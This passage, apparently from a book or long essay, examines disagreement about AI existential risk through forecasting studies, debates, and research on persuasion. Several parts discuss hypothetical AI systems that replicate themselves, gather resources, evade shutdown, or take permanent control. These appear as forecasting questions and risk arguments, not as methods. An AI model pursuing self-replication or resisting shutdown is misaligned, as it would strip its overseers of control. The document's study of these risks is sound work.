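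They then scored each question by how far its answer would move a person on average. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux, the score is:

P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D measures the distance between a new probability q and an old one p:

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The logarithms (to base 10) give weight to small probabilities, because a move from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 per cent. In one of their examples, Alice thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe and a 35 per cent chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If AI gains that ability, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28 per cent, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7. The score for this crux is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.0045. An oracle who told her whether AI would cause a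 catastrophe would score about 0.217, so her crux scores roughly 2 per cent as much as the oracle. The concerned group's best questions had about the same score as her crux.

A crux that moves one person may do nothing for the gap between two, so Rosenberg and colleagues scored that separately. The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation. For a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael, it works like this:

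| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Catastrophe, if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's estimates into a probability of about 22 per cent that the crux would come true. The pair would be 30.3 points apart if it did and 19.2 if it did not, so their expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the study's logarithmic measure, resolving the crux would be expected to close 5.35 per cent of the disagreement. This question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

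Blake and Yael would be further apart if the testers found the abilities. They expect to converge only because they both think a negative result is more likely, and that result would make Yael slightly less worried. A negative result cannot be known before the end of 2030. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake to a positive result, raising their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent, but gave that result only a 1 per cent chance.

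The wording is also ambiguous. One sceptic said that models might have the three abilities in a weak form: "Yes, but only barely". A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on LessWrong thought that one of the criteria would take a team of human engineers to meet, because leading models run on specialised hardware. People who have different events in mind when they answer "yes" will seem to disagree about what that answer implies.

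At least one of the other cruxes may already be settled. The question was whether by 2030 an AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the open problems on David Hilbert's list of 1900, or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's Claude in 2026. To count, prompts to an AI also had to identify the key pieces of the solution, as judged by a panel at Open Philanthropy, so the answer depends on how much of the proof was Alpöge's own. In 2023 the median sceptic gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median concerned participant 10 per cent.

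Solving such a problem is one of AI's most striking achievements, but by the participants' own estimates it should barely affect their views on risk or narrow the gap between the two groups. The median concerned forecast was 20 per cent if AI solved such a problem and about 24 per cent if it did not. The median sceptical forecast was 0.12 per cent if it did and 0.10 per cent if it did not. However, participants made these forecasts in ten minutes, and people do not always change their minds as they predict. For example, concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but political attention was the most common reason they gave for lowering them.

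### A quarrel between people who expect powerful AI

The sceptics and the concerned participants in this project agreed that people could build "powerful AI", meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance of its arrival by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. The definition leaves out physical skill, so it falls a little short of general AI.

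They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, and when:

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Powerful AI by 2100, but not widely used | 20.4% | 4% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| At least one severe outcome from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| The same, between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| The same, between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
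| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The "severe outcomes" were extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in human well-being. The median sceptic put the chance of at least one of them over the thousand years at 30 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 40 per cent. (Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the total.) The sceptics therefore thought AI fairly dangerous in the long run, but they expected the danger to come slowly because some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and businesses and governments would take time to adopt new systems or might decide against them.

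Part of the gap comes from the wording of the main question. Under the project's definition, AI taking permanent control but leaving a few million people alive doesn't count as an existential catastrophe. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, who otherwise agreed with the concerned group, put the chance of extinction at about a fifth of the chance of extremely bad outcomes from AI. Rewording the question would bring some people closer together, but a large disagreement would remain, because the forecasts for the death of most of humanity were 1 and 32 per cent.

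### Slow change or a stronger species

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, so they found sudden extinction hard to believe. The concerned group pointed out that many large mammals went extinct on most continents after humans arrived, and thought the extraordinary claim was that people would go on flourishing beside something much more intelligent.

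These starting points lead the two groups to multiply different probabilities. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi noticed that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned list the things that must go right for it to survive. If a sceptic names five steps to disaster and gives each a probability of 0.3 once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of disaster is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. If someone names three conditions for survival and gives each a probability of 0.9, the chance of survival is about 73 per cent, which leaves a 27 per cent chance of disaster.

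Both calculations are correct, but they describe the same future, so each list can be used to check the other. If survival requires all three conditions, a sceptic who puts the risk of disaster at 0.24 per cent must be more than 99.7 per cent sure of each one. If disaster requires all five steps, someone who puts the risk at 27 per cent must give the steps an average probability of about 77 per cent. Either person may find that they do not believe one of these numbers, and the two can then argue about that condition or step rather than about the total.

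The concerned participants also gave more weight than the sceptics to long chains of theoretical reasoning, such as the argument that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics preferred base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. One of them, Gus, said he had spent enough time on thought experiments at college to be suspicious of them.

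This apparent clash of epistemic principles meets only some of Lynch's conditions for a deep disagreement. Both groups shared the goal of an accurate forecast, and their preferred methods give incompatible answers. But they also accepted a further principle that could be used to decide between the methods, which is that a method deserves trust if its forecasts come true. Otherwise they would have had little reason to join a forecasting project. Each side relies on more than one method. The argument about large mammals itself appeals to a base rate, and the sceptics' list of steps to extinction is theory.

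The groups differ more in how they weigh shared methods than in which methods they accept. The dispute may still be hard to settle, because a forecaster's record on 2030 may be a poor guide to their accuracy about 2100. Past cases can also be ambiguous. Blake, one of the sceptics, cited the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000 as an example of theorising that came to nothing. Someone else could argue that little went wrong because programmers had spent years fixing the fault.

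### Other explanations

The participants' reasons may not fully explain their forecasts. For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most from a rise in superforecasters' estimates of the risk. The concerned would learn most if at least three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates, which would make no difference to the median sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were probably treating a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence, rather than following the crowd, but they could not separate the two explanations.

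The choice of participants also limits what the project can show. The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, and its sceptics had already been through a tournament full of arguments about AI in 2022 and had stayed below 1 per cent. They were therefore likely to be hard to persuade in 2023. The project shows that such a disagreement can persist through long and careful discussion, but not how often ordinary disagreements about AI do.

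Another possibility is that some people are more pessimistic about everything. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's data to show that people who worry about AI also tend to worry more about seemingly unrelated catastrophes. It suggests that the experts are probably too pessimistic, because superforecasters who are too optimistic find out when their forecasts fail, while experts may get no such correction in their work.

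Later results complicate that suggestion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. The superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the AI progress that occurred, while experts had given it 24.6 per cent. Superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. AI models reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

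These errors are evidence against the assumption that AI will change things slowly, which much of the sceptics' case depends on. They are weaker evidence about danger, because a system can improve faster than anyone expected and still remain under control. The two groups were equally accurate on the other questions, so an outsider has no general reason to defer to either.

### Arguments on a podcast

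Adversarial collaborations are slow and need willing opponents. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) instead looked for the sources of disagreement in existing interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They used several language models to break the interviews down into conclusions and supporting premises. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values, and two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers.

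The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments from different speakers. On existential risk, 82 per cent of 9,182 pairs had incompatible conclusions. The figure was about 37 per cent for AI's effect on jobs and 26 per cent for its effect on human relationships. Opponents on existential risk disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and seldom about current facts. Values and definitions mattered more in the debate over AI companions, where speakers disputed what counts as genuine human connection.

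The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they differ over how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects defences to keep pace with threats, as spam filters do, because new techniques spread quickly through the industry. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because immensely complex software would have to stay free of faults forever, with no second chance after a mistake.

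The sample is narrow, since it comes from one podcast whose host chooses the guests. Three-quarters of the conclusions also relied on at least one premise that the speaker left unstated and the models had to infer. Speakers left values unstated more often than any other kind of premise, so a disagreement about values would be the easiest kind to miss. The main finding still fits the adversarial collaboration, whose participants also argued about causes and forecasts and hardly at all about morals.

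Koçak and colleagues suggest that evidence can resolve disagreements about causes. It can resolve many of them, but LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether the world could recover from losing control of a superintelligence, and nobody should test that directly. They can test smaller versions of the question, such as whether developers notice and correct the misbehaviour of weaker systems, but they may still disagree about how much the results imply about stronger ones.

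### Acting without agreement on the odds

Some arguments for precaution try to avoid the dispute over probability. The philosopher Richard Chappell has offered a minimal argument from uncertainty, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody is in a position to be very confident that advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe.
2. So everyone should give such a catastrophe a probability that is too high to ignore.
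3. Society should take serious precautions against a disaster this large if its probability is too high to ignore.
4. So society should take serious precautions against AI.

A person who puts the risk at 1 per cent and one who puts it at 25 per cent can both accept this if they agree that both numbers are above the threshold for action. Several of the institute's sceptics thought both were. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", one of them wrote. Another saw no difference in the right policy response to a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance that AI would kill 60 per cent of humanity, and called both "too damn high". The median sceptic put the chance of deaths on about that scale at 1 per cent.

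One sceptic, with the alias Claire, is below the threshold. She put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.0000001 per cent, or one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, that makes eight expected deaths, and few governments would slow a major technology to prevent that many. Chappell's argument has to persuade Claire that she cannot be so sure, and it has a good chance of doing so. To justify her figure, she would have to be wrong only about once in a billion forecasts of similar difficulty, and the superforecasters' record on AI progress is far less accurate than that.

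A single probability also doesn't show how much someone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, recommends asking advisers how strong the evidence is for a risk and, separately, how strong it is against. The answers give a range. Its lower end, called belief, is the weight of the evidence for the risk, and its upper end, called plausibility, is one minus the weight of the evidence against it. If an adviser gives a weight of 0.02 to the evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe and 0.3 to the evidence that it won't, the range runs from 0.02 to 0.7. Another adviser, with much better evidence, might give a range from 0.09 to 0.11. Both might say "10 per cent" if asked for one figure, but the first has far more reason to pay for research before doing anything expensive.

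### Costs, tiny probabilities and the burden of proof

When a precaution has large drawbacks, whether to adopt it depends again on the disputed probability. Suppose a rule would remove one-thousandth of the risk of extinction but would delay new medicines, causing 100,000 deaths. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12 per cent expects the rule to save 0.0012 × 0.001 × 8 billion = 9,600 lives, and should oppose it. Someone who puts it at 20 per cent expects the rule to save 1.6 million lives, and should support it. If the delay caused only 1,000 deaths, both should support the rule. So the minimal argument can lead people who disagree about the probability to support precautions with small drawbacks, but it doesn't settle how large a drawback they should accept.

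The effects of precautions are uncertain too. A pause by careful companies might let careless ones catch up, and a government with the power to stop AI research might misuse it. An opponent of regulation can say that nobody can be very confident these things won't happen. Anyone arguing for precautions then has to compare their dangers with those of AI, which requires at least a rough idea of how likely each is.

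Some defenders of precaution count everyone who might live in future if humanity survives, which makes their calculations favour the rule even at the sceptics' probability. But the same calculations would favour it at one in a trillion, and would favour precautions against any number of far-fetched disasters. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward. A risk of 1 per cent is different, since people sensibly insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that in any one year.

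The two sides also disagree about who has to prove what. A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, but companies can release most software without doing so. Yampolskiy treats AI like the medicine, since he counts the lack of a guarantee as a reason for alarm. LeCun treats it more like software, which developers improve as problems appear. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. They added that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

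This objection is serious against costly restrictions but weaker against modest rules, because reasonable people also reject the belief that AI is safe enough to leave unregulated, and they would share the consequences of acting on it. Neither side can claim that its preferred policy is neutral. They would do better to argue about how the burden of proof should grow with the power of a system and the cost of the rule, as it does for medicines and aircraft.

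### Joint statements

People who disagree about the dangers of AI have sometimes written down what they agree on. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of academics in signing a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It contained no probability estimate or policy proposal, which made it easy to sign but limited its practical use.

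More specific proposals have come from smaller groups. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who fears that people will lose control of AI, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who is wary of heavy regulation, published a joint article in *Time* in 2024. They called for whistleblower protections and for leading companies to disclose new capabilities, the goals they train models to follow and their risk assessments. Boeree's *Anti Debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI Policy* describes an "anti-debate" between the two. After some ordinary debate about whether governments should step in, each had to make the best case for the other's view, attack his own, and look for a solution that combined them.

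*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo and several colleagues, describes superhuman AI arriving within a few years. In November 2025 they wrote an article with Kapoor and Narayanan for the magazine *Asterisk*. Both groups agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably pursue intended goals, that AI should not control critical systems, and that transparency and auditing are worthwhile. They also agreed that if strong general AI arrived soon, it would not be a normal technology.

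Kapoor and Narayanan could accept this last point without expecting the event, so the article turned part of a disagreement about AI's nature into one about timing. The shared policies make sense under either forecast, because audits would help to show which forecast is right and would cost little if the danger is small. The signatories did not have to agree on whether to pause development or how much economic growth to give up for safety. On those questions, a 0.12 per cent risk still justifies different laws from a 20 per cent risk.

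## Which kinds of argument have changed minds

Joint statements let people act together without changing their opinions, but a few prominent people have changed theirs and described how it happened. Researchers have also begun to measure how a talk, an interview or a conversation with a chatbot affects people's beliefs.

### Demonstration

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in May 2023. Asked whether these systems would become more intelligent than people, he said, "I have suddenly switched my views" (Fortune, 2023). In the interview *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), he traced the change partly to PaLM, a Google language model that "shocked" him because it could explain why a joke was funny. For 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had assumed that brains were better than the programs that imitated them.

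Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* describes another, more theoretical reason Hinton had. Many copies of a digital model can run at once and immediately share what each one learns, whereas people must teach one another slowly. People knew before PaLM that digital models could be copied. But this advantage matters little while the models are weak, and the joke helped convince Hinton that they no longer were.

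Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on losing control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument "intellectually" but went on with his work, "somehow looking the other way", because he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries off. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning. He cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. Russell's argument had not changed, but ChatGPT had removed the belief that allowed Bengio to set it aside.

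Douglas Hofstadter gave up his view of chess in 1996 but did not conclude that Deep Blue could think. In a 2023 interview with Kim, *Doug Hofstadter*, he described a much larger change of mind. He said that human-level AI had once seemed "infinitely far away", and that having one's core beliefs collapse was "a very traumatic experience". His change of mind was less sudden than Hinton's. Melanie Mitchell, his former doctoral student, writes in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence* that he told a group of Google engineers in 2014 that he was terrified. Yet in 2022 he was still publishing GPT-3's absurd answers to trick questions. He also kept some doubts, and The Decoder (2023) quotes him as calling it "a deep mistake" to treat systems with no experience outside text as perfectly reliable authorities about the world.

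None of the three had doubted that general AI was possible in principle. Hofstadter told Kim that he had seen no reason why computers could not rival human intelligence, and Bengio had thought human-level AI plausible. Hinton said in *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024) that he had always thought superintelligence was a long way off and that people could worry about it later. The demonstrations changed their views about how soon such AI would arrive. A demonstration persuades people who already accept that performance is evidence of the ability in question, so it does little to change the mind of someone like Walter about whether machines understand.

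Their reasons were mixed with feelings, as Bengio admits. He writes that it hurts to think one's life's work may be destructive, and that this pain pushes researchers towards reassuring arguments. He also writes about his love for his 20-month-old grandchild, which could have the opposite effect. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026), he still gives his children's future as a motive. Love for a child is a good reason to take a small risk seriously, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk is.

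The three conversions are also not independent, so they give an outsider weaker evidence than three separate discoveries would. Bengio credits a talk by Hinton for the point about copies sharing knowledge, and Hofstadter brought up an interview in which Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work. Conformity probably doesn't explain Hinton's own change of mind, since he spent decades defending neural networks against most of his field and says "I'm very good at ignoring what other people say". That habit also makes it harder for other people to correct him. As of June 2026, he still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Fortune (2026).

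### The people who did not move

LeCun has seen the same systems as his fellow prizewinners, and he builds AI himself. In October 2026 he said in Seoul that language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most of the physical world is much harder to predict. He pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported these remarks in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). On this view a system can be good at mathematics without understanding the world, so another mathematical proof by an AI should do little to change his mind. A robot that could do the chores in an unfamiliar house without special training should give him more reason to change it.

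A month later he gave a calculation, which appears in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of about three bytes each, which comes to something under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with roughly two megabytes a second arriving through the optic nerve:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 MB ≈ 115 terabytes

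LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. His arithmetic is right, but the number of bytes in a signal doesn't measure how much a learner can get from it. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives several gigabytes and learns little. Children blind from birth grow up with ordinary human intelligence, though they can hear, touch and handle things, so their case weakens the calculation more than the idea that a learner needs contact with the world. LeCun still expects machines to reach human level by learning how the physical world behaves, and he founded a company to build systems that do this.

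Mitchell's view has not changed much either. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (August 2026), she was still explaining why AI does not "think" or "reason" as people do. She learned the subject from Hofstadter and has followed the same programs for decades, so differences in information or training are unlikely to explain why he is terrified and she is not. They disagree over what fluent output shows about the system behind it. Hofstadter's change of mind is a reason to look at that question again, but the fact that Mitchell has largely kept her view is about as strong a reason to doubt his answer.

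News coverage of changes of mind is also selective. Outlets report when a famous scientist changes sides, but not when one tries ChatGPT, finds errors and thinks no more about it.

### Starting from what the listener believes

A demonstration works only if the listener agrees about what counts as evidence. An argument built on premises the listener already accepts requires less agreement. John Locke described this kind of argument in 1690 as pressing someone "with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions".

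Arguing from a listener's own beliefs doesn't beg the question, even though the arguer assumes those beliefs without proving them. Someone begs the question by relying on a premise that the listener would accept only if they already accepted the conclusion. Ines would do this if she told Walter that a machine can think because thinking is just a kind of computation, since Walter doubts that thinking is computation. He can't make that objection when she argues from his own beliefs, even if she doesn't share them.

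Suppose Walter says that a machine's answers are never really its own, because they come from its training. Ines asks him about his best pupil, who once found a proof that he had never seen. Whose proof was it? Hers, says Walter. Ines asks where the pupil learned the rules she used, and Walter says, with some pride, that he taught her nearly all of them. He is now committed to three claims:

1. If an answer comes from training, it is not the learner's own.
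2. The pupil's proof came from her training.
3. The proof was her own.

The three claims cannot all be true, but Ines has not shown which is false, so Walter can choose which to reject. He will not give up the third, and the second is a matter of record, so he revises the first. He now says the proof was the pupil's own because she wanted to find it and would have been disappointed if she had failed. This is a better objection than his original one about training, and it concerns whether a machine can want anything. Ines may now ask whether a proof would be any less a pupil's own if she were bored and did it only for the marks.

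The method can expose an inconsistency, but it cannot show that the listener's remaining beliefs are true. If Walter had been willing to say that the proof was really his, Ines would have had no further argument from his premises. A speaker can also use the method insincerely, arguing from a doctrine she thinks is nonsense. This does no harm if she says so, and her motives don't affect whether the inference holds.

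Hofstadter did something similar to himself. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had argued that symbols have meaning when they reliably track things in the world. By 2023 he thought that chatbots' words often did so. He told Kim that he therefore had to start assigning meaning to them, and he went on to attribute ideas, thinking and "some degree of consciousness" to the chatbots. He called this a slippery slope, and the steps may not all follow. But he could not easily reject the first step without abandoning a theory he had published more than forty years earlier.

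Experiments suggest that fitting an argument to the listener helps. In a 2015 paper, the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported that conservatives supported universal health care more when the case for it appealed to purity than when it appealed to fairness, which liberals tend to stress. But an essay about purity and disease may persuade by arousing disgust. An argument phrased in a listener's values may also persuade partly because it seems to come from their own group. The exchange with Walter left less room for such influences, because he could write down the three claims and check them alone.

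### Looking for the crux

Ines found Walter's inconsistency by luck and good questions. People can search more deliberately, and the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a method it calls double crux. It goes roughly like this:

1. The two people put their disagreement into one sentence, and each says how confident they are that it is true.
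2. Each lists the beliefs that support their answer and asks of every one, "If I learned that this was false, would I change my mind?" Those that pass are that person's cruxes.
3. They look for a crux they share, which one of them believes and the other denies.
4. They argue about that instead, or go and find out, repeating the search if they get stuck.

The method needs more goodwill than a debate, because each person has to tell an opponent where their own view is weakest. In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against LeCun and Mitchell. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, later searched the debate for cruxes.

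Byrnes found that the speakers spent much of the debate on other subjects. They moved between whether the danger exists, what governments should do about it, and whether talking about it distracts from present harms. They also meant different things by "threat". LeCun argued that there is none because people will solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit the threat so that they would solve it. Byrnes compares this to fires in a city. An onlooker may say that fires are no great danger because they seldom spread, but the fire chief who keeps them from spreading has to think about the danger all day.

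LeCun and Mitchell were on the same side for nearly opposite reasons. LeCun thought human-level AI might be 5 to 20 years away, through his own research rather than language models. Mitchell thought it would not happen in the foreseeable future. Byrnes suggests that LeCun's position depends mainly on his belief that he knows, in outline, how to build an AI that stays subservient. If he became convinced that his design would produce a system with goals of its own, he would also have to drop his argument that good people's AIs will stop bad people's, since there would be no good AIs. None of this would matter to Mitchell, who doesn't expect the design to work at all. Byrnes would start by asking her whether anyone can be 99 per cent sure that such AI is more than thirty years off.

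He would also ask Mitchell whether a danger can be real when nobody has a tested mathematical model of it. He imagines astronomers watching a fleet of alien ships approach the Earth. Nobody would call the odds of disaster negligible, even though they could not be calculated. Of his suggestions, this question is the most likely to touch a framework commitment, because it is about what counts as a reason. The example is a sensible way to raise it, since it appeals to a judgement that Mitchell probably shares.

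These are an opponent's guesses, made from watching a debate, and neither LeCun nor Mitchell has to accept them. There is little sign that searching for cruxes changes people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project, which was built around cruxes, produced almost no convergence. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, published about a year after the Munk debate, mentions many further debates with his friend LeCun, whose views on some of the issues remained very different. In October 2026 LeCun professed "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The search for cruxes does help people avoid arguments that can't work on a particular opponent, such as using on Mitchell one that could only work on LeCun.

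### An evening at Harvard

Most people encounter these arguments in an audience. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard to about 180 people about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin of the physics department for 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on the 89 attendees whose anonymous survey answers from before and after the event could be matched.

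The survey asked how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, and the mean, taking the middle of each range, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The changes depended heavily on how much people said they had already heard about the subject:

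| Earlier exposure | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

Among those who had heard only a little, 60 per cent moved up and none moved down. Only two experts moved, both down, which would happen by chance one time in four if each was as likely to move up as down.

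Someone who has already weighed an argument learns nothing by hearing it again, so a good argument and a bad one would both move newcomers most. The table therefore doesn't show that the argument fools only the ignorant, or that experts are too set in their ways to listen. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to take in the counterarguments. That is possible, but nobody asked the experts about it.

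The researchers also found that people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, and they take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. But fear, or admiration for a fluent speaker, could make someone more confident too. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its estimates were already far above those of AI researchers before the talk. The study had no comparison group, and one of the researchers was the speaker. The second survey came at the end of the evening, so nobody knows what these people thought a month later. The question about earlier exposure also came only at the end, when someone shaken by the talk might have decided they had known very little.

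### Interviews with researchers

Vael Gates had longer conversations with better-informed people. In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, most of whom had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates presented them with the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, which is dangerous, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

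The researchers were split on both arguments. Fifty-five accepted the first at some point in the conversation. Those who resisted it often said that engineers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, that testing would catch it, or that people have badly aligned goals too. Gates reports in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* that expecting general AI to arrive was close to a prerequisite for worrying about it. This fits Bengio's experience with Russell's book.

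Five or six months later Gates wrote to 86 of them, and 82 answered. About half said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new in their work. Those who had said during the interview that they had changed their mind about something were much more likely to report a lasting effect. Whether they had found the arguments valid, and when they expected general AI, didn't help predict a lasting effect.

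This follow-up was longer than in most studies of persuasion, but participants gave only a yes-or-no answer, and they gave it to the person who had tried to persuade them. "A lasting effect on your beliefs" might mean that someone became more worried, less worried or merely more interested. Nobody measured whether Gates's own views had changed. The interviewer in *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, who questioned effective altruists about their doubts, did report this. After a series of long, enjoyable conversations, the interviewer found only a few of the sceptics' arguments convincing and had not meaningfully changed position.

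Gates's interviews also contain some rare evidence about views on whether general AI is possible, rather than whether it is dangerous. Thirty researchers said at some point that general AI would not happen. Nine of them also gave a date by which it might, and in the four cases that the project checked, the date came later in the conversation. The most common reason for saying "never" was that they couldn't see it coming from current progress, but Gates had asked whether it would ever happen by any method, including ones not yet invented. Some of the nine may have noticed that they were answering a narrower question. That is a real and reasonable change, but it is closer to clearing up a verbal dispute than to being argued out of a conviction.

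In a pilot study with Collin Burns, Gates gave 28 researchers introductory readings on AI safety. The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field to philosophical ones, and several disliked an emphasis on fear or speculation. They rated a short series by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt highest and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lowest. This may reflect a sound preference for evidence or greater trust in colleagues, and we can't tell which from the ratings. The ratings also measure liking, informativeness and agreement, and a piece can easily get agreement by saying little that is controversial. A reader of the study pointed out that Steinhardt's series hardly discusses the dangers of AI.

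### Arguing with a chatbot

Controlled trials with thousands of people give much firmer evidence, though on other subjects. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, 2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence. GPT-4 Turbo then argued with them for three rounds, about eight minutes in all, responding to the evidence each person had given. A comparison group chatted with the model about an unrelated topic.

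Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. In the first experiment, about a quarter of those who argued with the chatbot ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2 or 3 per cent of the control group. A professional fact-checker rated 128 of the chatbot's claims and found one misleading and none false.

Costello and his colleagues then tested why the chatbot changed people's minds. The effect largely disappeared when they told it to persuade without using facts or evidence. In another experiment, led by Esther Boissin, some participants were told they were talking to a human expert, and the chatbot persuaded them about as well as it persuaded people who knew it was a chatbot. So neither a friendly manner nor special trust in machines explains the result. The people who had seemed impossible to persuade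 had mostly never met anyone who knew enough to answer their arguments.

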